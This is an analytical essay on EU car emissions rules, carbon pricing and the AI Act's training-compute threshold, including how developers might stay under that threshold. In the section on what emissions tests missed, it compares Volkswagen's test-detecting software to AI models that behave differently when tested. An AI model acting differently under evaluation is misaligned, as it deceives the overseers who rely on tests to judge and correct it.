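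The committee's credits would directly loosen the limit before 2035. The Brussels Times reports that steel could count for up to 3 per cent towards a carmaker's target from the day the law takes effect until the end of 2034. In 2030 that would raise the effective limit from 49.5 to 52.8 grams, and the largest possible share of petrol cars from 45 to 48 per cent.

### The rating decides how many engines a carmaker can sell

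An 87.5 per cent cut from the 2021 level of 110 grams of CO2 per kilometre gives a limit of 13.75 grams. If a carmaker's other cars are all battery cars, the largest share of its sales that can be cars with engines is 13.75 divided by those cars' official rating in grams. That share is 12.5 per cent for petrol cars rated at 110 grams and 62.5 per cent for plug-in hybrids rated at 22 grams.

A plug-in hybrid's rating depends heavily on the share of its driving that regulators assume will be electric. They must assume it because laboratory tests can measure what the car emits when the engine runs and how far it goes on a full battery, but not how often its owner will plug it in. The assumed share, called the utility factor, rises with the car's electric range. A car that emits 147 grams with the engine running is rated at 22 grams (15 per cent of 147) if regulators assume 85 per cent electric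 driving, and at 74 grams if they assume 50 per cent.

The EU has decided to lower, in two steps starting in 2025, the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electricity. The change makes a large difference to the official emissions of an older plug-in version of BMW's X1, which had a fairly short electric range.

| Car | Official rating (grams per km) | Largest share of sales at an 87.5% cut |
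|---|---|---|
| Petrol car at the 2021 level | 110 | 12.5% |
| Plug-in hybrid at a fifth of that level | 22 | 62.5% |
| BMW X1 plug-in hybrid, original utility factor | 45 | 31% |
| The same car, factor from 2025 | 96 | 14% |
| The same car, next factor | 122 | 11% |

All three rows describe the same BMW and driver. Changing the assumption cuts the number of these cars that BMW could sell by almost two-thirds, far more than the 2.5-point difference between the Commission and the committee does.

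Partly because of these ratings, an 87.5 per cent cut in emissions does not mean that 87.5 per cent of new cars will run on batteries. Leroy cites a simulation by the French institute IMT in which battery cars reach 36 per cent of sales in 2030 and 68 per cent in 2035.

### What the tests missed

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The software tracked the car's speed, how long the engine had run, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on laboratory rollers. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

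This limit covered a different pollutant but, like the carbon dioxide limit, depended on a laboratory test. An engineering team at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A regulator who only repeated the official test would have found nothing wrong. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when they are tested.

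Carmakers could legally get low carbon dioxide ratings because the old European test was short and gentle, and it allowed choices such as low-resistance tyres and a fully charged starter battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official ratings with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. It found that real emissions exceeded the ratings by about 8 per cent for cars sold in 2001 and by about 40 per cent for those sold in the mid-2010s. Much of the reduction in official ratings over those years therefore did not occur on the road.

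In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2021), the economist Mathias Reynaert studied how carmakers responded to the EU's first binding emissions limit. They reduced official emissions ratings by 14 per cent through better technology and gaming of the test, but hardly changed the mix or size of the cars they sold. Reynaert found that the policy missed its emissions target and did not raise welfare.

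The EU then introduced a more realistic test from 2017 and required new cars from 2021 to carry a meter that records how much fuel they burn. Petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20 per cent more than their ratings. An error of that size does limited harm if it is stable and similar for all cars, because the regulator can set a stricter limit to compensate.

Plug-in hybrids exceeded their official ratings by much more. Those registered in 2021 emitted about 3.5 times their rating. Those registered in 2023 emitted about 135 grams per kilometre, according to meter readings collected by the European Environment Agency, which is nearly five times the official 28. The ratio grew mainly because newer models have longer electric ranges, which lowered their ratings, while their drivers burned about as much fuel as before. The official method assumed that these cars ran on electricity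 for more than 80 per cent of their distance, but the real share was closer to a quarter. Many are company cars whose drivers do not pay for their own petrol.

If plug-in hybrids rated at 22 grams made up 62.5 per cent of a carmaker's sales and emitted 135 grams in use, the firm's real average would be 84 grams, six times the limit. If petrol cars instead made up 12.5 per cent of sales and emitted 20 per cent more than their rating, the real average would be 16.5 grams. In this case, a cruder rule based on engine type would come closer to the intended outcome than the emissions limit.

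The second reduction in the utility factor was due to apply from 29 November 2026, according to the Council's June report. Salini argued in May for keeping the existing factor, because a stricter one would sharply raise plug-in hybrids' official ratings and make them less useful for meeting the targets. It would, but the higher ratings would be closer to what the cars emit. If one in every five cars a carmaker sells is such a BMW, the change from 96 to 122 grams raises its average by about 5 grams. For a firm already at its limit, that would mean almost €500 in fines per car sold.

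Both the Franco-German deal and the committee's text would freeze the factor until the end of 2029. Leroy reports that the committee attached stricter conditions. A plug-in hybrid would need an electric range of 120 kilometres instead of 80, its maker would have to build it in Europe, and the car would have to cut its own power if nobody had charged it in the last 750 kilometres. From 2030 officials would update the factor every year from real driving data, and could correct a carmaker's average afterwards. This correction is the best remedy in any of the proposals, because a carmaker would gain little from a car that performs well only in the test. Carmakers would also bear the risk that drivers don't charge their cars, so they might build cars that are easier to plug in.

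### Heavier cars under limits that depend on weight

The EU adjusts each carmaker's emissions limit for the weight of its cars, so that the limits are not much harder to meet for makers of large cars than for makers of small ones. Between 2020 and 2024, a firm whose cars were 100 kilograms heavier than average was allowed about 3.3 extra grams of CO2 per kilometre. This kind of allowance can encourage firms to add weight, but in Europe the incentive was small because an extra 100 kilograms usually raises a petrol car's emissions by more than 3.3 grams. Since 2025, firms with heavier cars have instead had slightly stricter limits, because many of the heaviest new cars are now electric.

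Japan's fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a much stronger incentive to add weight. They sorted cars into weight classes and set a lower target for each heavier class, so a few extra kilograms could move a car into an easier class. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), found that models clustered just above each class boundary, and that the clusters moved when the government moved the boundaries. If weight had not affected compliance, the number of models would have varied smoothly with weight.

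Ito and Sallee estimated from the size of the clusters that carmakers had made about 10 per cent of Japanese cars heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra danger at around $1 billion a year.

The argument for adjusting emissions targets by weight is that a flat standard applied to each car separately makes the same improvement much more expensive for makers of heavy cars, and a weight allowance evens out these costs. Credit trading also evens them out, without giving makers a reason to add weight, so the case for the allowance is weak where trading or pooling exists. The EU allows pooling but still adjusts for weight, which looks more like a concession to makers of large cars than an economic necessity.

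### Which car rules have survived

Politicians have treated the EU's emissions limit as a ban. The EPP Group, the European People's Party's group in Parliament, described the November vote as support for reversing the "combustion engine ban". Euronews' *MEPs deal another blow to Green Deal with softer car emissions targets* (2026) called the vote a U-turn from 2023. Regulating emissions rather than engine type did little to protect the rule from the anger that a ban attracts.

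Because the rule was an emissions target, it was easy to loosen by degrees. Negotiators could argue over the size of the cut, its timing and credits, and even the committee's version would still require a much larger cut than the 55 per cent due in 2030. Rules on sales shares are just as easy to adjust, however. Britain weakened its sales mandate in 2025 but kept it in force.

California required zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids to make up 35 per cent of each carmaker's sales for the 2026 model year and 100 per cent by 2035, and eleven other states had adopted the rule. California may set its own car standards only with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel the waiver under a law that lets a simple majority overturn recent federal regulations, and President Trump signed the measure in June. California and other states sued, arguing that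 a waiver is not a regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had reached the same view before the vote.

California's experience does not show that it should have limited emissions instead, because the same change of government also ended federal rules based on outcomes. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fines for missing the federal fuel-economy standard to zero, so carmakers could ignore it without penalty. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its own limits on greenhouse gases from cars.

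Canada comes closest to switching directly from a rule on the type of car sold to a rule on emissions. Its mandate required electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, to make up 20 per cent of sales in 2026, 60 per cent in 2030 and 100 per cent in 2035. Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended the 2026 target in September 2025 and announced in February 2026 that the government would replace the mandate with stricter limits on average emissions from new cars, together with rebates for buyers. The government expects electric cars to reach 75 per cent of sales by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2040, so the new policy is also less ambitious. Carmakers had objected mainly to the mandate's pace, and emissions limits strict enough to reach 75 per cent will require much of the same investment from them.

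## Carbon prices and caps as the alternative to a ban

The British ban and the EU's limit apply only to new cars, so they do not directly affect the roughly 250 million cars already on the EU's roads or how far people drive them. A price on carbon raises the cost of every litre of fuel, whichever car burns it.

### Charging for the carbon in the fuel

A government sets a carbon tax by choosing a rate, say €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and working out the tax on each fuel from its carbon content. A litre of petrol contains about 0.63 kilograms of carbon. When the petrol burns, the carbon combines with oxygen from the air to form carbon dioxide weighing 3.67 times as much, or about 2.3 kilograms. At €50 a tonne, the tax is therefore 11.5 cents a litre. Refineries and importers pay it, using the sales records they already keep for fuel duty, and recover most of it through higher pump prices.

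A carbon tax on fuel does not require exhaust tests. Someone who never plugs in a plug-in hybrid pays the tax on every litre, whatever the car's official rating, and software that recognises a laboratory test would not reduce the tax. A fuel tax cannot replace exhaust limits for nitrogen oxides, because those emissions depend on how hot the fuel burns and how well the car cleans its exhaust. Biofuels are harder to tax correctly, because officials must decide how much to deduct for the carbon that the plants absorbed as they grew.

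Cap-and-trade fixes the number of tonnes emitted and lets the price vary. The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has applied this to power stations and heavy industry since 2005. The EU issues a limited number of allowances, each worth one tonne, and reduces that number every year. It auctions most of them and gives the rest to industry for free. Firms measure their emissions and hand in one allowance per tonne at the end of the year. They can buy spare allowances from each other, and they pay a fine of €100 for each tonne they fail to cover.

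### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

If a government knew exactly what it would cost firms to cut emissions, it could get the same result from a tax or a cap. In practice it has to guess. If cuts turn out to be more expensive than expected, firms under a tax make fewer of them, while firms under a cap make the same cuts at a higher price. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which of these errors does more damage:

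Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Δ is the expected gain to society from setting a price instead of a quantity. c is how fast the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as cuts get deeper, and b is how fast the benefit of cutting one more tonne falls. b is large if damage rises steeply with emissions. σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of a tonne, a measure of how wrong its guess is likely to be. A price is better when c is larger than b, and a quantity is better when c is smaller. More uncertainty increases the advantage of the better option but doesn't change which one is better.

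Suppose the government expects the best cut to be 30 million tonnes, at which the last tonne costs €60 and brings €60 of benefit. Each further million tonnes raises the cost of the next tonne by €2, so c is 2. The true cost per tonne is equally likely to be €20 higher or €20 lower than expected, so σ² is 20 × 20, or 400. The government can charge €60 for each tonne emitted or order a cut of 30 million tonnes.

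| Cut in millions of tonnes | Damage rises slowly (b = 0.5) | Damage rises steeply (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut if costs are high | 22 | 27.5 |
| Best cut if costs are low | 38 | 32.5 |
| Cut under a price of €60 | 20 or 40 | 20 or 40 |
| Cut under a fixed quantity | 30 | 30 |
| Δ, the advantage of the price | €75 million | −€200 million |

In the first case, the price misses the best cut by 2 million tonnes and the fixed quantity by 8 million. In the second, the price misses by 7.5 million and the quantity by 2.5 million. The formula treats costs and benefits as straight lines near the expected optimum. Uncertainty about the damage does not affect the choice between a price and a fixed quantity unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

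Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the damage depends on the total built up over decades. One year's emissions from European cars barely change that total, which makes b very small and favours a tax. A cap makes more sense over several decades, or if warming beyond some level would cause abrupt damage. Anyone designing tradable permits for computing power would have to make the same comparison, but would know far less about b. The EU also had a practical reason to choose a cap, since EU taxes need every government's consent and a proposed carbon tax had failed in the 1990s.

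### Twenty years of the European carbon market

The first cap was higher than what the sectors would have emitted anyway, so they met it without having to cut emissions. Governments had set it from estimates because they had no reliable emissions data, and they gave away nearly all the allowances. In spring 2006 several countries reported that their 2005 emissions were well below expectations. The allowance price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). In 2007 it reached zero, because firms could not carry leftover allowances into the next trading period.

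The financial crisis then produced a second surplus of allowances. Steel output fell by 28 per cent between 2008 and 2009, and the allowance price dropped from €30 in 2008 to €2.75 in 2013. The price later rose from less than €10 in 2018 to €100 in early 2023, which Clean Energy Wire's *Understanding the European Union's Emissions Trading Systems (EU ETS)* attributes to reforms that cut the supply of allowances. A reserve now takes allowances off the market when too many are in circulation. The average auction price in 2025 was €73.43, according to ICAP, an international forum for governments that run carbon markets.

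By 2023, emissions from European power stations and industrial plants were about 47 per cent lower than in 2005, according to the European Commission, and the fall has since passed 50 per cent. The carbon price caused only part of this. The Commission says the drop in power-station emissions in 2024 came largely from more renewable and nuclear electricity. Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, attributes most of the 5.5 per cent fall in German industrial emissions in 2025 to a weak economy.

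To isolate a carbon price's effect, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled 483 estimates of this effect from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4 per cent, or 6.8 per cent after correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The figure is 7.3 per cent for the EU market, with a likely range of 4.0 to 10.5, and 5.4 per cent for British Columbia's carbon tax.

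If the carbon market lowered emissions by 7.3 per cent over the whole period to 2023, emissions in the EU sectors it covers would have fallen by about 43 per cent without it, instead of 47. The 7.3 per cent figure probably understates the market's effect, because the estimates mostly describe the early years, when the average price was about $20 a tonne. Only nine of the studies measured how emissions respond to price changes, too few to estimate the effect of a price of €70 or €100 a tonne. The studies found no clear difference in effect between taxes and caps.

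Colmer, Martin and colleagues, in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, found a larger effect on manufacturers. They used administrative records to compare French firms in the EU carbon market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent. The researchers found no sign that these firms shrank or moved polluting production to unregulated suppliers, and concluded that the cuts came from investment in cleaner production. Carbon prices were low in these early years, so firms may have been responding to prices they expected later.

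### A second market for road fuel

The EU's first carbon market leaves out petrol and diesel. In 2023, EU transport emissions were only 5 per cent below their 2005 level, while emissions from buildings had fallen by 32 per cent, according to the Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026), an Irish government factsheet. The second market, ETS2, will cover fuel for road transport and heating, and is meant to cut these emissions by 42 per cent between 2005 and 2030. Suppliers will hand in allowances for the fuel they sell, so the only change for drivers and households will be a higher price.

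ETS2 was due to start in 2027, but governments agreed in 2025 to delay its full effect until 2028. Suppliers already report their sales, and auctions begin in 2027. If the price goes above €45 a tonne (in 2020 money), a reserve will release extra allowances. In October 2026 ministers raised the release from 20 million to 40 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). That is roughly 4 per cent of a year's supply, so it would slow a price rise but not cap the price.

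A carbon price of €45 a tonne would add about 10 cents to a litre of petrol. The owner of a car that emits 110 grams per kilometre and covers 12,000 kilometres a year would pay an extra €59 a year, which is unlikely to affect anyone's choice of car. The fine for missing the EU's emissions limit for cars, roughly €400 a tonne, is a much stronger incentive, but it applies only to new cars.

If the ETS2 cap holds, weakening the 2035 car rule would not raise total emissions from road fuel and heating. More petrol cars would instead increase competition for the same allowances, raising bills for drivers and for households with gas boilers. But whether the cap holds depends on governments tolerating the higher price, and some already want to postpone ETS2.

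Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the Commission in November 2026 to oppose delaying the carbon price beyond 2028 (Clean Energy Wire, *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price*, 2026). Germany already charges €55 to €65 a tonne on these fuels, which puts its companies at a disadvantage while other countries charge nothing. Eight governments took the same side later that month (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026). A day later, the leaders of Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia called for a delay until 2030 (Euronews, *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030*, 2026). The war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, which made it a worse time to introduce the carbon price.

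The older market's cap may be loosened too. It will shrink by 4.4 per cent a year from 2028, but in July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing this to 3.7 per cent from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036 (European Commission, *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*).

### Norway's car taxes

Norway has nearly ended sales of new petrol cars without banning them. Battery cars made up about 96 per cent of new cars sold in 2025. Parliament set a target in 2017 for all new cars to be emission-free by 2025, but dealers could still legally sell petrol cars.

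Norway's main instrument was tax. Norwegians pay 25 per cent value-added tax (VAT) on a new petrol car, plus a registration tax that rises with the car's weight and emissions of carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The government exempted battery cars from the registration tax in 1990 and from VAT in 2001. The Norwegian Electric Vehicle Association compared two versions of the Volkswagen Golf to illustrate the effect.

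| | Petrol Golf | Electric Golf |
|---|---|---|
| Import price | €22,046 | €33,037 |
| Registration tax | €6,269 | €0 |
| VAT | €5,512 | €0 |
| Scrapping fee | €249 | €249 |
| Price to the buyer | €34,076 | €33,286 |

The electric Golf cost €11,000 more to import than the petrol one but €790 less to buy. The registration tax depends partly on measured emissions, so it works partly as an outcome-based rule, but it would not have closed the gap alone. If buyers had paid VAT on both cars, the electric Golf would have cost about €41,500, or €7,500 more than the petrol one. The VAT exemption closed the rest of the gap, and it depended entirely on the type of motor. A very economical petrol car got no VAT relief, and a heavy electric SUV got more than a small electric hatchback because it cost more.

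Norway's policy was technology-specific, like the tax and subsidy Smith proposed for Britain, but much more generous. Over 240,000 kilometres, the petrol Golf would emit about 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The registration tax and the VAT exemption together favoured the electric version by about €14,500, or roughly €535 per tonne avoided if carbon were the only reason for the policy. The exemptions cost the treasury tens of billions of kroner a year, and the government has been withdrawing them. Since 2023, buyers have paid VAT on the part of an electric car's price above a threshold.

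Other countries would find it hard to copy this. Norway already taxed cars heavily, so it could favour battery cars by exempting them, whereas a country with low car taxes would have to pay subsidies. Norway also has abundant hydropower and no large carmaker to protect. Battery cars paid little or nothing on toll roads and could use bus lanes. Even so, Norway's mix of cars changed much more slowly than sales. Electric cars first outnumbered petrol cars on the road in September 2024, when there were still more diesel cars than either.

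### Bans and prices together

The broadest evidence on combining policies comes from *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, Science, 2024). The study covers 1,500 climate policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. An algorithm searched each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport for sudden, lasting drops that economic growth, population and weather did not explain. It had no information about when policies began. The researchers then checked which policies the country had introduced or tightened around the time of each drop.

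Researchers found 63 large drops in emissions, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most followed a combination of policies, and taxes and carbon prices were prominent in the combinations that worked. Bans on coal power stations or combustion-engine cars produced large drops only alongside taxes or other price incentives, as with coal power in Britain and cars in Norway.

Britain is a better example than Norway for comparing carbon prices with bans. From 2013 the government charged power stations a carbon tax on top of the EU allowance price, which made coal less profitable than gas, and it later set a date for closing the last coal plants. Norway had a target instead of a ban, so its record is mainly evidence for taxes.

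The finding about car bans is weaker than it sounds because the method detects sudden drops, while a sales ban works slowly, since old cars stay on the road for years. Most governments that have announced a ban on new petrol cars have not yet put it into effect. Countries that adopt several policies at once may also be trying harder in ways the database does not record.

The results also seem to conflict with the American model by Holland and colleagues, in which a ban added nothing to a full tax on carbon damage. But real carbon prices on road fuel are usually well below the estimated damage, and a price does nothing about a shortage of chargers, so a second policy can still help.

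*Energy and Climate Policy in a DSGE Model of the United Kingdom* (Batten and Millard, 2024) compares a carbon tax with bans on household use of petrol or gas, using a model of the whole British economy. The tax on petrol is the rate per tonne multiplied by a fixed amount of carbon per unit of fuel. The tax reduces energy use by households and firms, and it moves electricity generation from gas to renewables because power stations pay it too. The bans take effect overnight and without warning. Households switch to electricity if it is a good substitute, but use less of it if it is a poor one. National output falls and inflation rises for a while under both policies. The model leaves out the damage from climate change, so it cannot show which policy is worth its cost. A ban announced ten years ahead would also be less disruptive than the ones simulated.

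Sturge, Burke and colleagues (2024) modelled carbon prices of £40 and £80 a tonne in *Extending the UK Emissions Trading Scheme to heating and road transport fuels* and found that neither would be enough to reach Britain's climate target without other policies. In their model, the same price reduced emissions more in heating than in road transport, partly because drivers already pay fuel duty. The purpose of fuel duty is to raise revenue, but at the 2024 rate of about 53 pence a litre it was equivalent to about £230 per tonne of carbon dioxide. For road transport, Sturge and colleagues recommend strengthening existing policies first.

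They also point to surveys in which most British people support, or at least do not oppose, a ban on combustion engines, even though a ban can cost more than a carbon price and can also hit poorer households. Support for carbon prices rises when governments return the money to the public, and at £80 a tonne the revenue would reach 0.62 per cent of national income. But returning the money does not always save the policy. Canada's federal government returned most of the revenue from its carbon charge on household fuel as rebates, but Mark Carney's government cut the charge to zero in April 2025, and British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax at the same time.

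## The training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act

Like a petrol tax, the EU's AI Act starts from an input, the computing used to train a model, but only to decide which models need closer supervision. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out.

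The duties for ordinary general-purpose models start at a much lower compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Its developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

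### What happens above the line

Article 52 of the AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the compute threshold, or once they know that it will. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run starts, because by then they have committed the chips.

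The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and hacking. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

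When notifying the Commission, a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. This is hard to show before training, when there is no model to test. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a decision after six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*.

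The threshold is legally easy to change. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, which it writes itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas changing the 2035 limit for cars requires a new law. Yet the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change as of April 2026. The Commission's website describes the threshold as "currently under review".

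### Counting the operations

One of two methods Erben and colleagues describe for counting training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed actually achieved. That share is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The other method works from the size of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

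N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes another 4 FLOP per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the parameters used.

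Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second each. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would have needed about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could compare that time with the data centre's records.

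Across 23 models, the hardware-based and formula-based estimates of training compute differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would therefore require both and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10^25 floating-point operations and the formula gives 8 × 10^24, the mean is 9.5 × 10^24, which puts the model below the Act's threshold of 10^25. The choice of method hardly matters for the largest models, but it can decide the status of a model near the threshold.

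Which computing counts towards the threshold is less clear. A recital, a part of the Act that guides its interpretation, mentions the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model writes). Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much computing. That reason is weaker now that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used about 20 per cent of the computing for its R1 model after the main run. Erben and colleagues would count all computing that directly changes the finished model's parameters and leave out failed experiments.

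Developers could also understate their totals. Cloud companies keep billing records that would reveal a large training run, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Outsiders can estimate compute from a model's test scores, but when the research group Epoch AI tried this on models with published compute figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

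### Picking out the top 10 to 20

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 published models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which newer models had already overtaken. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would be above the threshold at three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007.

The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate of training compute, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above that level.

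A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a manageable number of models only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects, in its central scenario, about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 528 in its optimistic one.

The Commission could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models would have exceeded it, including Google's older Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25. But developers could not plan around a threshold that moves whenever a rival announces a bigger model, and a leading developer could shift it by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that reviews the threshold twice a year.

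Any threshold that moves with the most advanced models also releases older models from supervision, although they are no less dangerous than before. That is acceptable if the aim is to learn early what new models can do, but a moving threshold is a poor way to keep a particular dangerous ability under control.

### For and against compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models to examine. It is easy to measure early and hard to game, since a developer who trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model. It also rises with development cost, so a compute threshold spares small firms. The number of users would help identify the most widely used models, but it is unknown until release.

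Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against this approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates. Much smaller models soon outperformed it, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took about a fifth as much compute to train. Hooker also argues that neither the EU threshold nor the American one has a clear scientific basis, that a fixed threshold goes out of date, and that counting only compute ignores the quality of the training data.

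Erben and colleagues concede much of this, but answer that the Commission can classify a dangerous small model individually and can revise the threshold. Both answers depend on officials acting in time, and the Commission has not changed the threshold despite requests to do so since at least 2025.

Heim and Koessler are more convincing on harmless large models, since crossing the EU's threshold only triggers further checks. Hooker's objection is stronger for dangerous small models, which the threshold misses. This matters less if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, because regulators can then study them there and prepare before smaller models catch up.

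### How fast the line drifts

The computing needed for a given ability falls as developers find better training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, compared how well 231 models predicted text. It estimated that the computing needed for the same performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the current rate could be quite different. Skill at predicting text is also only a rough guide to other skills, such as hacking.

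If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The slow and fast ends of the estimate give 3 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^23. The largest training runs have grown four- to five-fold a year. A regulator would therefore have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same ability, but raise it to keep covering only the leading models.

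| Years after setting the line at 10^25 | To catch the same ability (÷3 a year) | To catch the leaders (×4.5 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

After two years the two lines differ by a factor of about 180. Lowering the threshold would bring in many old and weak models, because the compute count doesn't distinguish models trained with last year's methods from those trained with today's. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering it as a last resort.

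Raising the threshold has a drawback too, because it gives less warning of dangerous abilities. Suppose such an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to produce it falls threefold each year. Developers could then produce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 3.6 years, but with less than 10^26 after 1.5 years. The higher threshold therefore shortens the time in which every model with that ability is under supervision by about two years.

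DeepSeek has trained a strong model with far less compute than the EU threshold. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many standard tests, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Even with the extra compute DeepSeek used to build R1 from V3, the total is less than half the EU threshold.

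### Ways to stay under it

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, writing the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on it takes another 3 × 10^23. The total is 2.3 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold, even though the student has gained abilities from a teacher that may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to write text that other developers could reuse, although the recital mentions it. Excluding it makes no difference in this example, because the total would pass the threshold only if it included the teacher's own training.

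A developer can also build on existing models. Fine-tuning and similar improvements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25.

A similar problem arises if a developer joins ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each into one. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, so the combined model would stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They admit that this could let a developer hide compute, but say there is no evidence that anyone has combined models for that reason.

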